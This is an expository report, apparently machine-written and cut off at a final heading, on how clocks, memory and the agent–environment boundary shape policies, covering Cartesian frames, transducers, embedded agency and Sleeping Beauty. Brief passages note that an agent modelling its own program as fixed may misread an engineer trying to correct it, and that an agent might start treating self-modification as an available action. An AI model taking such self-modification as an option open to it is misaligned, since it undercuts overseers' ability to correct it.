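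Their example is a T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees whether its goal lies up or down from the far end of a corridor. The corridor has 2n cells that look alike, and at the junction the agent must choose a direction. If its memory is a sliding window of recent observations and actions, the window must cover more than 2n steps, or the agent will have forgotten the goal by the time it arrives. A policy of period 3 solves the maze for every n while using only the current observation and the clock:

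- If the goal is up, the agent sets off at time 0. If the goal is down, it waits one step first.
- In the corridor, it moves forward at clock readings 0 and 1 and waits at reading 2.
- At the junction, it goes up if the clock reads 1 and down if it reads 2.

An agent that sets off at once reaches the junction at time 3n+1, and one that waits reaches it at time 3n+2, so the clock readings differ as required. The clock contains no information about the goal. The agent stores that information in its position, by being one step early or late, and recovers it by comparing its position with the clock. So the maze shows that a small clock can replace a long window, though the agent still has to store information. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that their method amounts to ordinary Q-learning with the clock reading added to z.

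In the theory of infinite decision processes, a clock is a separate kind of memory. *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2022) lists a step counter separately from finite general-purpose memory, and notes that strategies using only a step counter are also called Markov strategies. Sometimes the two together are not enough. *Strategy Complexity of Mean Payoff, Total Payoff and Point Payoff Objectives* (2021) constructs a process in which the agent has to repeat choices that the process has just made. The number of options keeps growing, so no finite memory can record them all, and knowing the time does not help because the choices are random.

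Whether we count the agent's clock as memory can completely change how much memory it needs. In *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026) ask how much value an agent must lose if it has only B bits of memory. They let its rules vary with time and don't count the clock toward the B bits. By this count, the coloured track requires no memory. If the clock had to fit in the agent's memory, no finite amount would be enough for a deterministic agent. The colours alternate regularly as it moves forward, so its actions would eventually settle into a repeating cycle, while the correct actions never do.

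To find what a free clock leaves undone, Kutay and colleagues look for situations in which the agent must act differently depending on something it can no longer observe. If its memory and current observation do not identify the situation, it has to be wrong some of the time, and they turn the frequency and cost of these mistakes into a lower bound on the loss. In one example, a target moves at random around a ring of K positions, and the agent earns 1 whenever it names the current position. It sees the position at the start, and after that it sees either the position, with probability q, or only the latest movement. If 2^B divides K, the smallest possible loss is

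γ(1-q)/(1-γ) × (1 - 2^B/K).

With 16 positions, q = 1/4 and γ = 0.9, an agent with two bits loses at least 5.06 of the return of 10 that it could get with four bits. Using a different rule at every step does not help, because knowing the time does not help it predict random movements.

### One policy that reads a clock, or several policies

We can describe a time-varying policy as a list of rules or as a single rule that takes the clock reading as an input. Both allow the same behaviour, but they can lead to different results when a neural network has to learn the policy. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (Loussouarn, Nayak and Leung, 2026) compares one network that reads the clock with separate networks for each phase of a repeating schedule. In that paper's tasks, the environment changes from phase to phase, whereas the coloured track stays the same.

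In a 20-phase task of positioning high-altitude communication platforms, the single network did better when each phase lasted 100 steps, and the separate networks did better when each lasted 500 or more. Enlarging the single network did not make it match the separate networks there, so the problem was not simply its size. But separate networks divide up the training data. When Loussouarn and colleagues made all ten phases of a pendulum task identical, the single network did much better with 5 million training steps in total, because each separate network got only about 500,000.

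Separate networks can also make choices that hurt later phases. In a grid world with two phases, one goal gives a reward of 1 in the first phase but leaves the agent behind a wall in the second. Another goal gives a slightly smaller reward and leaves the way open. The single network learned to choose the smaller reward in almost every episode. The separate network for the first phase chose the larger reward in 90% of episodes, because its training covered only that phase. The designer avoids this mistake by including the value of everything that follows when choosing each rule.

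Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent learn what to store as well as how to act. Their algorithm adjusts both to raise the total reward, while earlier methods typically trained the memory to predict future observations. It compared favourably with two such methods on five tasks. For episodes of fixed length, they allow a separate rule for each step. For endless runs, they use one fixed rule for updating the memory and another for choosing actions, since the agent could not store an infinite list of rules. The policy can still vary with time, because a fixed update rule can produce a clock, such as a stored bit that starts at 0 and flips at every step.

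## Two players writing a three-digit number

The coloured track and maze examples both start with numbered time steps. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, starts instead from a table of complete plans that doesn't include times. The table is enough to work out what an agent can still decide at each stage and what it can base those decisions on.

In Garrabrant's example, Yosef and Zoe write a three-digit binary number together. Yosef writes the first digit, Zoe writes the second and Yosef writes the third. Each can see the digits already written.

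A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's options, and an outcome in each cell. Here Yosef is the agent, Zoe is his environment, and the outcomes are the eight possible numbers. An outcome records the whole course of events, so each row is a complete policy.

Zoe has four options. She can write 0, write 1, copy the first digit or reverse it (write the opposite digit). Yosef has two choices for the first digit and four ways of choosing the third, which makes eight options:

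| Yosef's option | Zoe writes 0 | Zoe writes 1 | Zoe copies | Zoe reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 000 | 010 | 000 | 010 |
| 0, then 1 | 001 | 011 | 001 | 011 |
| 0, then copy Zoe | 000 | 011 | 000 | 011 |
| 0, then reverse Zoe | 001 | 010 | 001 | 010 |
| 1, then 0 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 1, then 1 | 101 | 111 | 111 | 101 |
| 1, then copy Zoe | 100 | 111 | 111 | 100 |
| 1, then reverse Zoe | 101 | 110 | 110 | 101 |

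We could describe Yosef's plans in more detail by giving a third digit for each of the four possible pairs of first and second digits. There are 16 such rules, so with two choices for the first digit he would have 32 plans. But if he starts with 0, he never meets a pair that starts with 1, so plans that differ only in what they prescribe for those pairs have identical rows. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats identical rows as the same act, which brings the 32 plans back to eight.

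### What Yosef can observe

In this framework, observing something means being able to base choices on it. A property of the outcome is observable if, for any two rows a and b, the agent also has a row equivalent to "if the outcome has the property, do a; otherwise, do b".

Zoe's digit fails this test. Let a be "0, then 0" and b be "1, then 0". Yosef would need a row that starts with 0 when Zoe's digit is 0 and with 1 when Zoe's digit is 1. He has no such row, and we couldn't add one. Suppose Zoe reverses the first digit. If Yosef starts with 0, she writes 1, so he should have started with 1. But if he starts with 1, she writes 0, so he should have started with 0.

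So the second digit is not observable, even though Yosef sees it before he writes the third. The test applies to all his decisions together, and he writes the first digit before he can see the second.

### Externalising the first digit

To separate the two decisions, Garrabrant externalises the first digit, which means treating it as something already settled outside the agent. The new table is built from the old one as follows:

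1. Put two rows in the same group if they give the same first digit in every column. This gives two groups of four, one starting with 0 and one with 1.
2. Let each new option for Yosef name one row from each group. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to do this.
3. Let each new column name a group and one of Zoe's four options, which gives eight columns.
4. To fill in a cell, take the row that Yosef's new option names for that group, and look up its outcome in the old table.

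Some of the new columns are identical. For example, if the first digit is 0, Zoe gets the same result by writing 0 as by copying the first digit. Removing the duplicates leaves four columns, one for each pair of first and second digits. Yosef's 16 options are then all the functions from those four pairs to a third digit.

Yosef has more options after losing a decision because his plan now has to cover both possible first digits. When he controlled the first digit, a plan that started with 0 didn't need to include what he would do after a 1. "Write 0" and "copy the first digit" were then the same plan if he started with 0, but now they are different.

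The second digit is observable in the new table because, for any two of the 16 functions, there is one that follows the first function when Zoe's digit is 0 and the second function when it is 1. Garrabrant therefore calls the second digit observable after the first digit has been written.

### Times as finer and finer partitions

The same construction works for any set of possible histories. A partition divides the set into groups so that each history belongs to exactly one group. For each time, we put two histories in the same group if they agree up to that time. Before anyone writes, all eight numbers are in one group. After one digit there are two groups of four, after two digits there are four groups of two, and at the end each number is in its own group. Each partition splits the groups of the previous one. Externalising the partition for a given time gives the agent that remains from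 that time onward.

To compare these agents, we also need a definition of control. An agent can ensure a property if one of its rows has the property in every column, and prevent it if one of its rows lacks it in every column. It controls the property if it can do both. Eight numbers form 256 different sets, each of which counts as a property, and going through them gives these totals:

| Digits written | Yosef's options | Properties he controls | Properties he observes |
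|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 162 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 256 |

At the start, Yosef controls whether the first digit is 1 and whether the third digit matches the second. Once the first digit is written, he no longer controls it, but he still controls whether the other two match. At the start, he observes only two properties, one that holds for every number and one that holds for none. After the first digit is written, he observes every property that depends only on the first two digits.

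The middle rows are the same because Yosef decides nothing while Zoe writes. So "observable after the first digit" means that every decision he still has to make can depend on Zoe's digit, not that he has already seen it. At the end he has only one option, so "if the property holds, do this, and otherwise do that" always amounts to that same option, and every property passes the test.

Garrabrant proves that this pattern is general. As the partitions become finer, the agent never gains control of a property and never loses the ability to observe one. It cannot gain control because if the later agent can ensure something however the earlier decisions went, the earlier agent can ensure it too, by making those decisions in any way and then acting as the later agent would. It cannot lose the ability to observe because if all of an agent's decisions can depend on a property, so can the ones that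 remain after it has made some. Garrabrant describes time as a ritual in which the agent gives up control in return for being able to base its choices on more things.

Another theorem is that an agent never both controls and observes the same property, provided the environment has at least one option. Garrabrant took this to suggest that a table without times might still contain an order in time, because whatever an agent can observe has to be settled before the agent chooses.

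### Yosef from now on, or Yosef at one moment

We can think about Yosef in two ways after he has written a 0. We can rule out every number that starts with 1, leaving the four that start with 0. Or we can keep all eight numbers and treat him as an agent with 16 options, who still specifies what he would do after a 1. Garrabrant calls the first view updateful and the second updateless, and prefers the second, which resembles Dai's decision theory.

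The two views are equivalent when the agent observes something perfectly. When it observes something only approximately, Garrabrant thinks the updateless view works better, because we can describe a part of the agent whose choices have very little effect when it doesn't make the observation.

We also have to choose whether "Yosef after the first digit" covers all his remaining decisions or just one of them. If the number had five digits and Yosef also wrote the fifth, the agent left after externalising the first digit would decide both the third and the fifth. To get Yosef at a single moment, we have to externalise his later decisions as well. In the three-digit case, Yosef at the moment of writing the first digit has two options, 0 and 1. His later self and Zoe are both part of the environment, and the table has 16 different columns, one for each way the other two digits can depend on the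 first.

In *Subagents of Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant uses "subagent" both for a member of a team, such as a footballer, and for an agent that has given up some options by making a commitment. The later Yosef is a subagent in the first sense, because he and the Yosef who writes the first digit form a team that has all the options of the original Yosef.

Garrabrant considers the agent from a time onward more natural than the agent at a single moment, but doesn't argue for this at length. One point in its favour is that the theorem about shrinking control does not hold for agents at single moments. Yosef choosing the third digit controls whether that digit is 1, but Yosef choosing the first digit does not, because his later self decides it.

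The dispute about the absent-minded driver involved the same distinction, between choosing for the rest of the trip and choosing only at the current exit.

### An agent that forgets

If an agent can only gain observations, it seems unable to forget anything. Garrabrant's account of time doesn't cover forgetting, so the answer below is an inference from the definitions.

Suppose first that Yosef forgets his own first digit, and that someone covers it before he writes the third. He can still choose either first digit and any of the four ways of responding to Zoe, so the original table has the same eight rows whether or not he remembers. Externalising the first digit gives him 16 options in both cases. One of these is "copy the first digit", which a forgetful Yosef could not carry out if somebody else had chosen that digit. Forgetting makes no difference in the original table because Yosef's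 plan specifies his first digit, so the plan can take that digit into account in advance.

It does matter if Yosef forgets something Zoe decided. Suppose Zoe writes the first digit and Yosef writes the other two. He sees Zoe's digit when he writes the second, but when he writes the third he has forgotten both digits and can't see them. He has four ways of choosing the second digit and two of choosing the third, so there are eight rows and two columns.

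Zoe's digit is not observable after she writes it, even though Yosef is looking at it, because one of his remaining decisions cannot depend on it. It is still not observable after he writes the second digit, and becomes observable only at the end, when he has nothing left to decide. So the theorem holds, but only because Yosef never counted as observing the digit he was going to forget.

We can still describe what happened by externalising his decisions out of order. If we externalise the third digit, the remaining agent decides only the second and can observe Zoe's digit. If we externalise the second digit instead, the remaining agent decides only the third and cannot observe Zoe's digit. So Cartesian frames can represent an agent that forgets, but not as a loss of observations in the chronological sequence.

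An agent without a clock has fewer rows in its table. In the A-then-B problem, an agent without a clock or a coin has only the rows AA and BB. Externalising its first action gives two groups with one row each, so the later agent has one option. With a clock, the agent has the rows AA, AB, BA and BB, and the later agent has four options, one for each way the second action can depend on the first. The table does not show why AB and BA are missing in the first case, so whoever draws it must already have checked which plans the agent can carry out.

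### What the tables leave out

A Cartesian frame describes what an agent could do, not what it will or should do. It has no probabilities, so it cannot express the result that tossing coins is worth 1/4 in the A-then-B problem. It also has no payoffs, although we can add them by using numbers as outcomes. Garrabrant and colleagues do this for a driver choosing between two roads. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is worth 5 in any weather. We would still need the probability of each kind of weather to say which road is better. Garrabrant suggests that a version in which agents choose probabilities could cover game theory, perhaps with added conditions such as continuity.

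Uncertainty about logic and mathematics is a harder problem. A frame starts from a set of possible worlds, but someone who doesn't know whether a large number is prime has to consider a case that is impossible. Garrabrant calls extending the framework to such uncertainty a major open problem. In a related puzzle, an agent receives a proof of what it will do and then has to decide what to do. Its decision determines whether it gets the proof, so Garrabrant would like to say that the decision comes earlier in some logical sense, even though the agent reads the proof first.

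Garrabrant is also unsure that nested partitions are the best way to represent time. An alternative is to consider every pair made up of something the agent can choose and something it can observe while choosing it, and to study how adding detail to one limits the other. A commenter asked whether "can choose" would mean controlling a result or only ensuring it, but then concluded that the two are almost the same for partitions.

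Garrabrant also points out that describing outcomes in less detail can make something observable. If Zoe ignores the first digit and we record only the last two, the second digit is observable from the start, because Yosef's first decision no longer affects the recorded outcome. This looks similar to learning something as time passes, and Garrabrant thinks one definition might cover both. A commenter argued against this on the grounds that externalising a decision keeps the same outcomes in the table, while describing them in less detail changes them.

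### Later work

Garrabrant (2021) briefly announced two papers. One, written with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, presents part of the framework to philosophers. The other is about factored sets, a related approach that Garrabrant also uses to study time. The paper for philosophers describes an agent over time mainly by comparing it before and after a commitment. A commitment deletes rows, so if Yosef commits to starting with 0, he goes from eight options to four, not to 16.

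*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) bases its model of agents on Cartesian frames, because they separate an agent from its environment while allowing it to be part of the world. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes the related argument that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the reference frame used to describe it. It leaves to future work the formal definition of a reference frame and which principles for choosing one are defensible. A Cartesian frame could supply part of the definition, since it specifies which choices belong to the agent. But it doesn't settle how to choose between frames, because the same eight numbers fit a table with Yosef as the agent, one with Zoe as the agent, and one with the two acting as a team.

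## A robot whose memory and program are part of the world

To draw a Cartesian frame, we must first decide which choices belong to the agent. For a physical machine, several answers can be reasonable. Take a robot vacuum cleaner with a bump sensor and two wheels. At each step the sensor reads "bump" or "clear", and each wheel turns forwards or backwards, which gives four commands: forward, back, turn left and turn right. Even if we treat the sensor and wheels as fixed, we can count the robot's memory as part of the robot or as part of the world it acts on.

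### One robot with two policies

Suppose the memory is a single bit that starts at 0, and the robot follows these rules:

| Sensor | Stored bit | Wheels | New bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear | 0 | forward | 0 |
| bump | 0 | back | 1 |
| clear | 1 | turn left | 0 |
| bump | 1 | back | 1 |

The robot backs away from a wall and turns once the sensor is clear. Let it run for two steps.

If the bit belongs to the world, like a notebook the robot carries, this table is the robot's policy. The robot observes the sensor and the notebook, and each action moves the wheels and writes a bit. The policy is memoryless and stationary because the same four rows apply at both steps.

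If the bit belongs to the robot, the robot observes only the sensor and controls only the wheels. Its policy is now a function of all the readings so far:

| Readings so far | Wheels |
|---|---|
| clear | forward |
| bump | back |
| clear, clear | forward |
| clear, bump | back |
| bump, clear | turn left |
| bump, bump | back |

This policy has separate parts for the two steps because the robot has had one reading at step 1 and two at step 2. The two tables have different inputs and outputs, but they describe the same machine, which moves around the room in the same way under both.

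The descriptions differ more in what they suggest the robot could have done instead. With six possible histories and four commands, there are 4^6 = 4,096 functions from histories to commands. There are also 8^4 = 4,096 ways to fill in the notebook table, but they produce only 736 of those functions. A robot with one bit can't use one rule at step 1, a second after a clear reading and a third after a bump, because it would need three notes to keep the rules apart. With two bits, it could follow any of the 4,096 functions.

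The history table also wrongly suggests that the robot has perfect recall, because no history occurs twice in a run. A robot that gets two clear readings encounters "clear, 0" both times and can't tell the steps apart.

Engineers often put memory outside the policy so that they can use methods designed for memoryless policies. *Learning Policies with External Memory* treats the agent as a set of memory bits plus a learner that sees them along with its observation. With enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the learner makes the whole agent behave optimally. The learner still has to discover what is worth storing, which can be hard. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *The act of remembering*, report that earlier attempts with binary memory worked poorly and that other forms of external memory did better. In *Belief Memory* (2026), an agent looks up its current observation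 in an external memory before each action and updates the memory afterwards.

Wilson (2025), in *On Decision-Making Agents and Higher-Order Causal Processes*, treats the memory as part of the agent. A deterministic agent is a policy from memory states to actions, together with a rule for updating the memory. Two agents with the same set of memory states are equivalent if they produce the same results in every environment, so it doesn't matter how an agent would update its memory after an action it never takes. The results include the contents of the memory, so a vacuum that moved exactly like ours but swapped the 0s and 1s in its memory would count as a different agent.

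### Transducers

To ignore the memory altogether, we can describe only what an observer outside the robot could record. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, do this with transducers. A transducer has two parts:

- a probability distribution p over its next output
- a rule T that gives a new transducer, T(i,o), for each input i and each output o that has a positive probability.

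The transducer draws an output o from the distribution p, receives an input i, and then becomes the transducer T(i,o), which works the same way. Equivalently, a transducer gives the probability of every finite sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs, where outputs never depend on later inputs.

The ways of playing the A-then-B problem are all transducers, with the same uninformative input at each step:

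- An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step outputs A or B with equal probability and then remains the same transducer.
- An agent that tosses once in advance also outputs A or B with equal probability. But after A it becomes the transducer "always A", and after B it becomes "always B".
- An agent with a clock outputs A and becomes a transducer that outputs B.

The two coin-tossing agents have the same first output distribution and differ only in which transducer they become afterwards. An agent's current transducer specifies everything it would do from now on, so we can state its policy after any history without mentioning the time. If the agent has the same transducer at two different times, its policy from then on is the same. A machine with n memory states can pass through at most n different transducers, so a machine with one state always remains the same transducer.

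Mixtures of transducers follow Bayes' rule. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be an "always A" machine or one that tosses a fair coin at each step to decide whether to output A. Its first output is A with probability 3/4. If it outputs A, the probability that it is an "always A" machine rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and the probability that its next output is A rises to 5/6. This is the same calculation as in Kuhn's theorem, where we keep only the plans that could have produced the player's past actions.

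The two descriptions of the vacuum give the same transducer, as long as we count sensor readings as inputs and wheel commands as outputs. If we also count the notes as outputs, we get a different transducer. So describing the robot as a transducer spares us from deciding where its memory is, but we still have to choose its inputs and outputs.

### When the best policy stays best

McGregor and colleagues prove that if all transducers are available, an optimal policy remains optimal after every history it can produce, in the sense that the remaining policy is optimal for the environment as changed by that history. Otherwise, the agent could have done better from the start by following the original policy except after that history, and switching there to something better.

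The argument fails if the agent's limited memory rules out the spliced policy. In the A-then-B problem without a clock, the best policy is to choose between A and B with a fair coin. After this policy has produced an A, its chance of producing B next is 1/2. A policy that chooses A only 1% of the time could also have produced that A, and its chance of producing B next is 99%. So the fair coin is no longer the best of the policies that fit the history.

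McGregor and colleagues show that the same thing can happen to an agent with any fixed number n of memory states. In their example, the agent has to give a special signal at the first step and then copy each of n possible readings. Copying perfectly requires all n states, but one of them also has to produce the signal. After the first step, a policy that hardly ever gives the signal would do better, although it would probably have failed at the start.

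They also ask when an observer can explain behaviour by a goal, in the sense that the behaviour is the only optimal way to achieve that goal. If every policy is available, this is possible exactly when the behaviour is deterministic. The proof uses an environment in which the agent loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from that behaviour. This makes the standard rather easy to meet, since even a musical box has the goal of playing its own tune. With limited memory, random behaviour can also qualify, as the fair coin does in the A-then-B problem. McGregor and colleagues give an example based on the absent-minded driver.

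### When the program can change

So far, the world has changed during a run while the policy has stayed the same. A policy can prescribe different actions at different times, but nothing that happens during the run changes the policy itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, for instance, the designer tries different policies and compares their results, but each policy's network weights stay fixed while it runs.

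It is reasonable to assume that a robot vacuum's program never changes. The electrical state of its processor changes constantly, but error correction keeps its program the same from day to day. The assumption is less safe for people, or for machines that engineers update. Someone who puts off her tax return because she expects to be just as willing to do it next month overlooks the chance that delaying will change her habits. A machine that models its own program as unchangeable will have trouble interpreting the actions of an engineer who is trying to correct it.

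Many standard methods do not work as they stand without the assumption of a stable decision rule. For example, inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from someone's actions. If the goal could change arbitrarily at every step, any sequence of actions would fit some sequence of goals, and we could not use the actions to predict what comes next. Basic results in planning and the economist's model of a rational actor also rely on this assumption.

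We can restore a fixed policy by moving the boundary again, so that the program counts as stored data, like the vacuum's bit. The fixed policy is then the processor's rule for carrying out instructions. This rule is the same for every program the processor can run, so it doesn't distinguish a vacuum from a chess computer. The designer now chooses what the memory contains at the start.

The forum post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* separates the parts that can change. It places internal states on the agent's side of the boundary and connects agent and environment with four maps, for observing, interpreting, deciding and acting. An agent can improve any of them, for example by cleaning its camera lens, adding memory, searching further ahead or building another arm. Only searching further ahead changes the policy as defined here. The post also warns that the boundary is part of our model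 of the world, not the world itself, and that an agent that discovers this might behave differently, for instance by starting to treat "become a different kind of agent" as one of its available actions.

### When the environment runs the program

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring moved the boundary between agent and environment in three stages. In the first, the agent outputs an action and the program it will use at the next step. In the second, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines the actual one. A separate computer runs the program in both of these stages. In the third, the environment runs it.

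Actions and observations then disappear from the formula. Let π1 be the initial program and πt the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of the sequence so far is

V(π1...π(t-1)) = the sum over all πt of ρ(πt | π1...π(t-1)) × [γt u(π1...πt) + V(π1...πt)].

The function ρ gives the probability that the environment produces πt next, given the sequence so far. The utility u, between 0 and 1, measures how good the sequence is, and γt is the weight of step t. The weights add up to 1. The best agent is the initial program π1 with the highest V(π1) among programs up to a given length. Without the length limit, the best program might be infinitely long.

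Suppose a designer can install a fast cleaning program or a careful one. The fast program is worth 1 for every step at which it is still running, but has a 10% chance of destroying itself at each step. The careful one is worth 0.8 and has a 1% chance. A destroyed program is worth 0 from then on. With weights γt = 0.1 × 0.9^(t-1), the values are

- fast: 0.1 × 0.81/(1 - 0.81), or about 0.43
- careful: 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.891/(1 - 0.891), or about 0.65.

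The designer should install the careful program. An agent that sat outside the world and could not be damaged would not have this reason to be careful.

Orseau and Ring give the example of a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent is a block of cells, and the utility function u is 1 as long as a certain pattern in the block, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good initial block has to avoid them. After the first step, the agent may drift away from its original cells, or its boundary may blur or disappear. They therefore warn that the notation πt can mislead, because it may refer only to the part of the world that the utility function evaluates.

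In this model, the programmers, who are themselves part of the environment, make the only real choice when they choose π1 before the run. In the designer's approach to the coloured track, everything is also fixed before the run, but the designer could rely on the agent to follow her list of rules. Orseau and Ring's programmers can choose only a starting point. Everything after that depends on ρ, and Orseau and Ring say we know far too little about the ρ of our own universe. No program does well everywhere, because for each program there is an environment that rewards every program except that one.

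### An agent without given inputs and outputs

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that Orseau and Ring still rely on a very intelligent designer who looks at the world from outside and selects an agent to put in it. An agent inside the world can't do this. They contrast Alexei, who plays a video game that he sees only on a screen and influences only through a controller, with Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can think about and modify herself.

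Emmy has no given input and output channels, because nothing in physics marks certain events as her observations and others as her actions. If the world contains another copy of her, a single calculation has results in two places, and it is unclear whether her output is what one body does or what both do. As with the copies in Dai's game, the answer affects which options she seems to have.

An agent that knows itself well can fail to evaluate its options, even when there is only one copy of it and the choice is obvious. Suppose it can take $5 or $10. If it knows that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is 0, so calculating its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 requires dividing 0 by 0.

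An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and looks for proofs of statements of the form "taking the $5 yields x, and taking the $10 yields y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10. One statement of this form, P, is "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields nothing".

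1. If P has a proof that the program can find, the program takes the $5 and gets $5.
2. It then never takes the $10, so "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever we can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, we can prove the statement itself. So P has a proof.

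With enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action, at moments it can't predict, so that it learns what the $10 is worth. But the agent then learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The applicant might get away with a single random theft, but nobody would hire an applicant with a settled policy of stealing.

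From outside, we can easily see the right answer by replacing one program with another and comparing the results. But this requires first dividing the world into an agent and a hole where the agent goes, and Demski and Garrabrant say that making this division is most of the work. The definition of a policy at the start of this report assumes the same division.

### Agents that predict their own actions

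Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, propose an agent that has beliefs about whole universes, each consisting of the agent and its environment. The agent is uncertain which universe it lives in, and therefore which policy it is running. It predicts both its next action and its next observation, and updates its beliefs on both.

Suppose two identical vacuums meet in a corridor. They get past each other if both keep left or both keep right. Each vacuum considers two universes equally likely. In one, every vacuum of this model independently keeps left 90% of the time, and in the other, every one independently keeps right 90% of the time.

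A conventional agent learns about its environment only from what it observes, so it assigns a probability of 1/2 to the other vacuum keeping left, regardless of its own action. The self-predicting agent also counts its own action as evidence. If it keeps left, it becomes 90% confident that it is in the first universe, so it expects the other vacuum to keep left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. This is evidential decision theory, and it can lead copies of an agent to cooperate where copies using causal decision theory would not.

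Keeping right also has an 82% chance of success, so the calculation does not determine which side the vacuum should choose. The 82% is correct only if the two universes accurately describe how the vacuums choose. If each vacuum broke the tie with its own coin toss, they would get past each other only half the time.

Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent must give some probability to the actual universe, including itself. Its predictions then converge on the truth, both about itself and about others. This is hard to arrange because changing the agent's initial beliefs to include the actual universe may change its behaviour, and therefore which universe is the actual one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that suitable beliefs exist, using an oracle that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. No computer can run the resulting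 agents exactly, and agents can predict one another consistently only if they all use the same oracle.

The approach removes the division by zero, provided the agent gives every possible history a positive probability. It can do this by including a universe where everything happens at random. But the resulting expectation can be well defined and still lead to bad choices. Suppose an agent believes that in 99% of universes it takes the $5 and keeps it, and that in the remaining 1% it malfunctions, takes the $10 and loses it. It then expects to end up with nothing if it takes the $10, so it takes the $5 every time and never finds out that it was wrong. Demski and Garrabrant had already described an agent that always turns left because it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits.

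Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this problem and prove a general version of it. For any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make exactly that policy look best. They add that self-prediction may make such traps worse, because the agent can take any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Random exploration could get the agent out of the trap, but it might also destroy the agent.

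An agent that plans perfectly ignores what its model of itself predicts it will do later and works out the best future actions instead. A simpler version compares only its present options and assumes it will then act as the model predicts. Aumann and colleagues' driver reasons in a similar way when she chooses at one exit and takes her behaviour at the other as given, but the agent's present action can also change what its model predicts.

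Meulemans and colleagues also point out that a conventional agent could behave exactly the same way if it were certain of a single environment with the same predictions built in. Only the two agents' beliefs would differ, much as the vacuum has two policies that produce the same movements. The agents would behave differently only if they used their uncertainty for something else, such as deciding what to explore.

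Every universe in this theory is a sequence of actions and observations, so Emmy's first problem remains. Somebody still has to decide which events in the world count as the agent's actions and which as its observations. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how such an agent could safely modify its own decision procedure or goals.

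## Sleeping Beauty: working out what day it is

An agent without a clock has to behave the same way at any two moments when its agent state is the same, but it can still assign a probability to being at each one. Philosophers call this a self-locating belief, meaning a probability about when or where one is, or which copy one is, rather than what the world is like. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, posed the standard test case, adapting an example from Piccione and Rubinstein.

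Some researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly, only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The wakings seem identical to her, and she knows the procedure in advance. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

There are three possibilities: "heads, Monday", "tails, Monday" and "tails, Tuesday". Elga argues in two steps that they are equally likely:

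1. Suppose Beauty learned that it was Monday. The researchers wake her on Monday whatever the coin does, so she should think heads and tails equally likely. "Heads, Monday" and "tails, Monday" therefore have the same probability.
2. Suppose she learned that the coin had landed tails. She has no reason to think Monday more likely than Tuesday, so "tails, Monday" and "tails, Tuesday" also have the same probability.

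Each possibility then has a probability of 1/3, and so does heads. In 100 repetitions, the researchers wake Beauty about 150 times, and about 50 of those wakings, or 1/3, follow heads.

### The case for 1/2

David Lewis replied that the answer is 1/2. Beauty gave heads a probability of 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew she would wake up however the coin landed. His argument rests on the premise, which Downey (2016) quotes and rejects, that Beauty gains no new "uncentred" evidence about the coin when she wakes. Uncentred evidence concerns the world as a whole, while centred evidence also concerns one's own place in it. On Lewis's view, Beauty learns only that she is now in one of the three possible wakings.

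If she splits the probability of tails equally between the two days, "heads, Monday" gets 1/2 and the other two possibilities get 1/4 each. If someone then tells her it is Monday, her probability of heads should rise to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and Lewis accepts this consequence. It is awkward because, as Winkler points out in *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy*, the researchers could put off the toss until Monday night. Beauty would then give a probability of 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet.

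Other halfers avoid this by keeping heads at 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday. Philosophers call them double halfers.

| | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Winkler illustrates the three positions with a sleeping pill. Half the people who take it sleep through the night. The other half wake once, go back to sleep, and don't remember it in the morning. Charlie takes the pill and wakes in a room with blackout shades, so he can't tell whether it is morning. A thirder thinks he should assign a probability of 1/3 to the pill having worked, and raise it to 1/2 if he opens the shades and sees the sun. According to Lewis, seeing the sun should raise the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, and according to a double halfer it should stay at 1/2.

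### Runs and points

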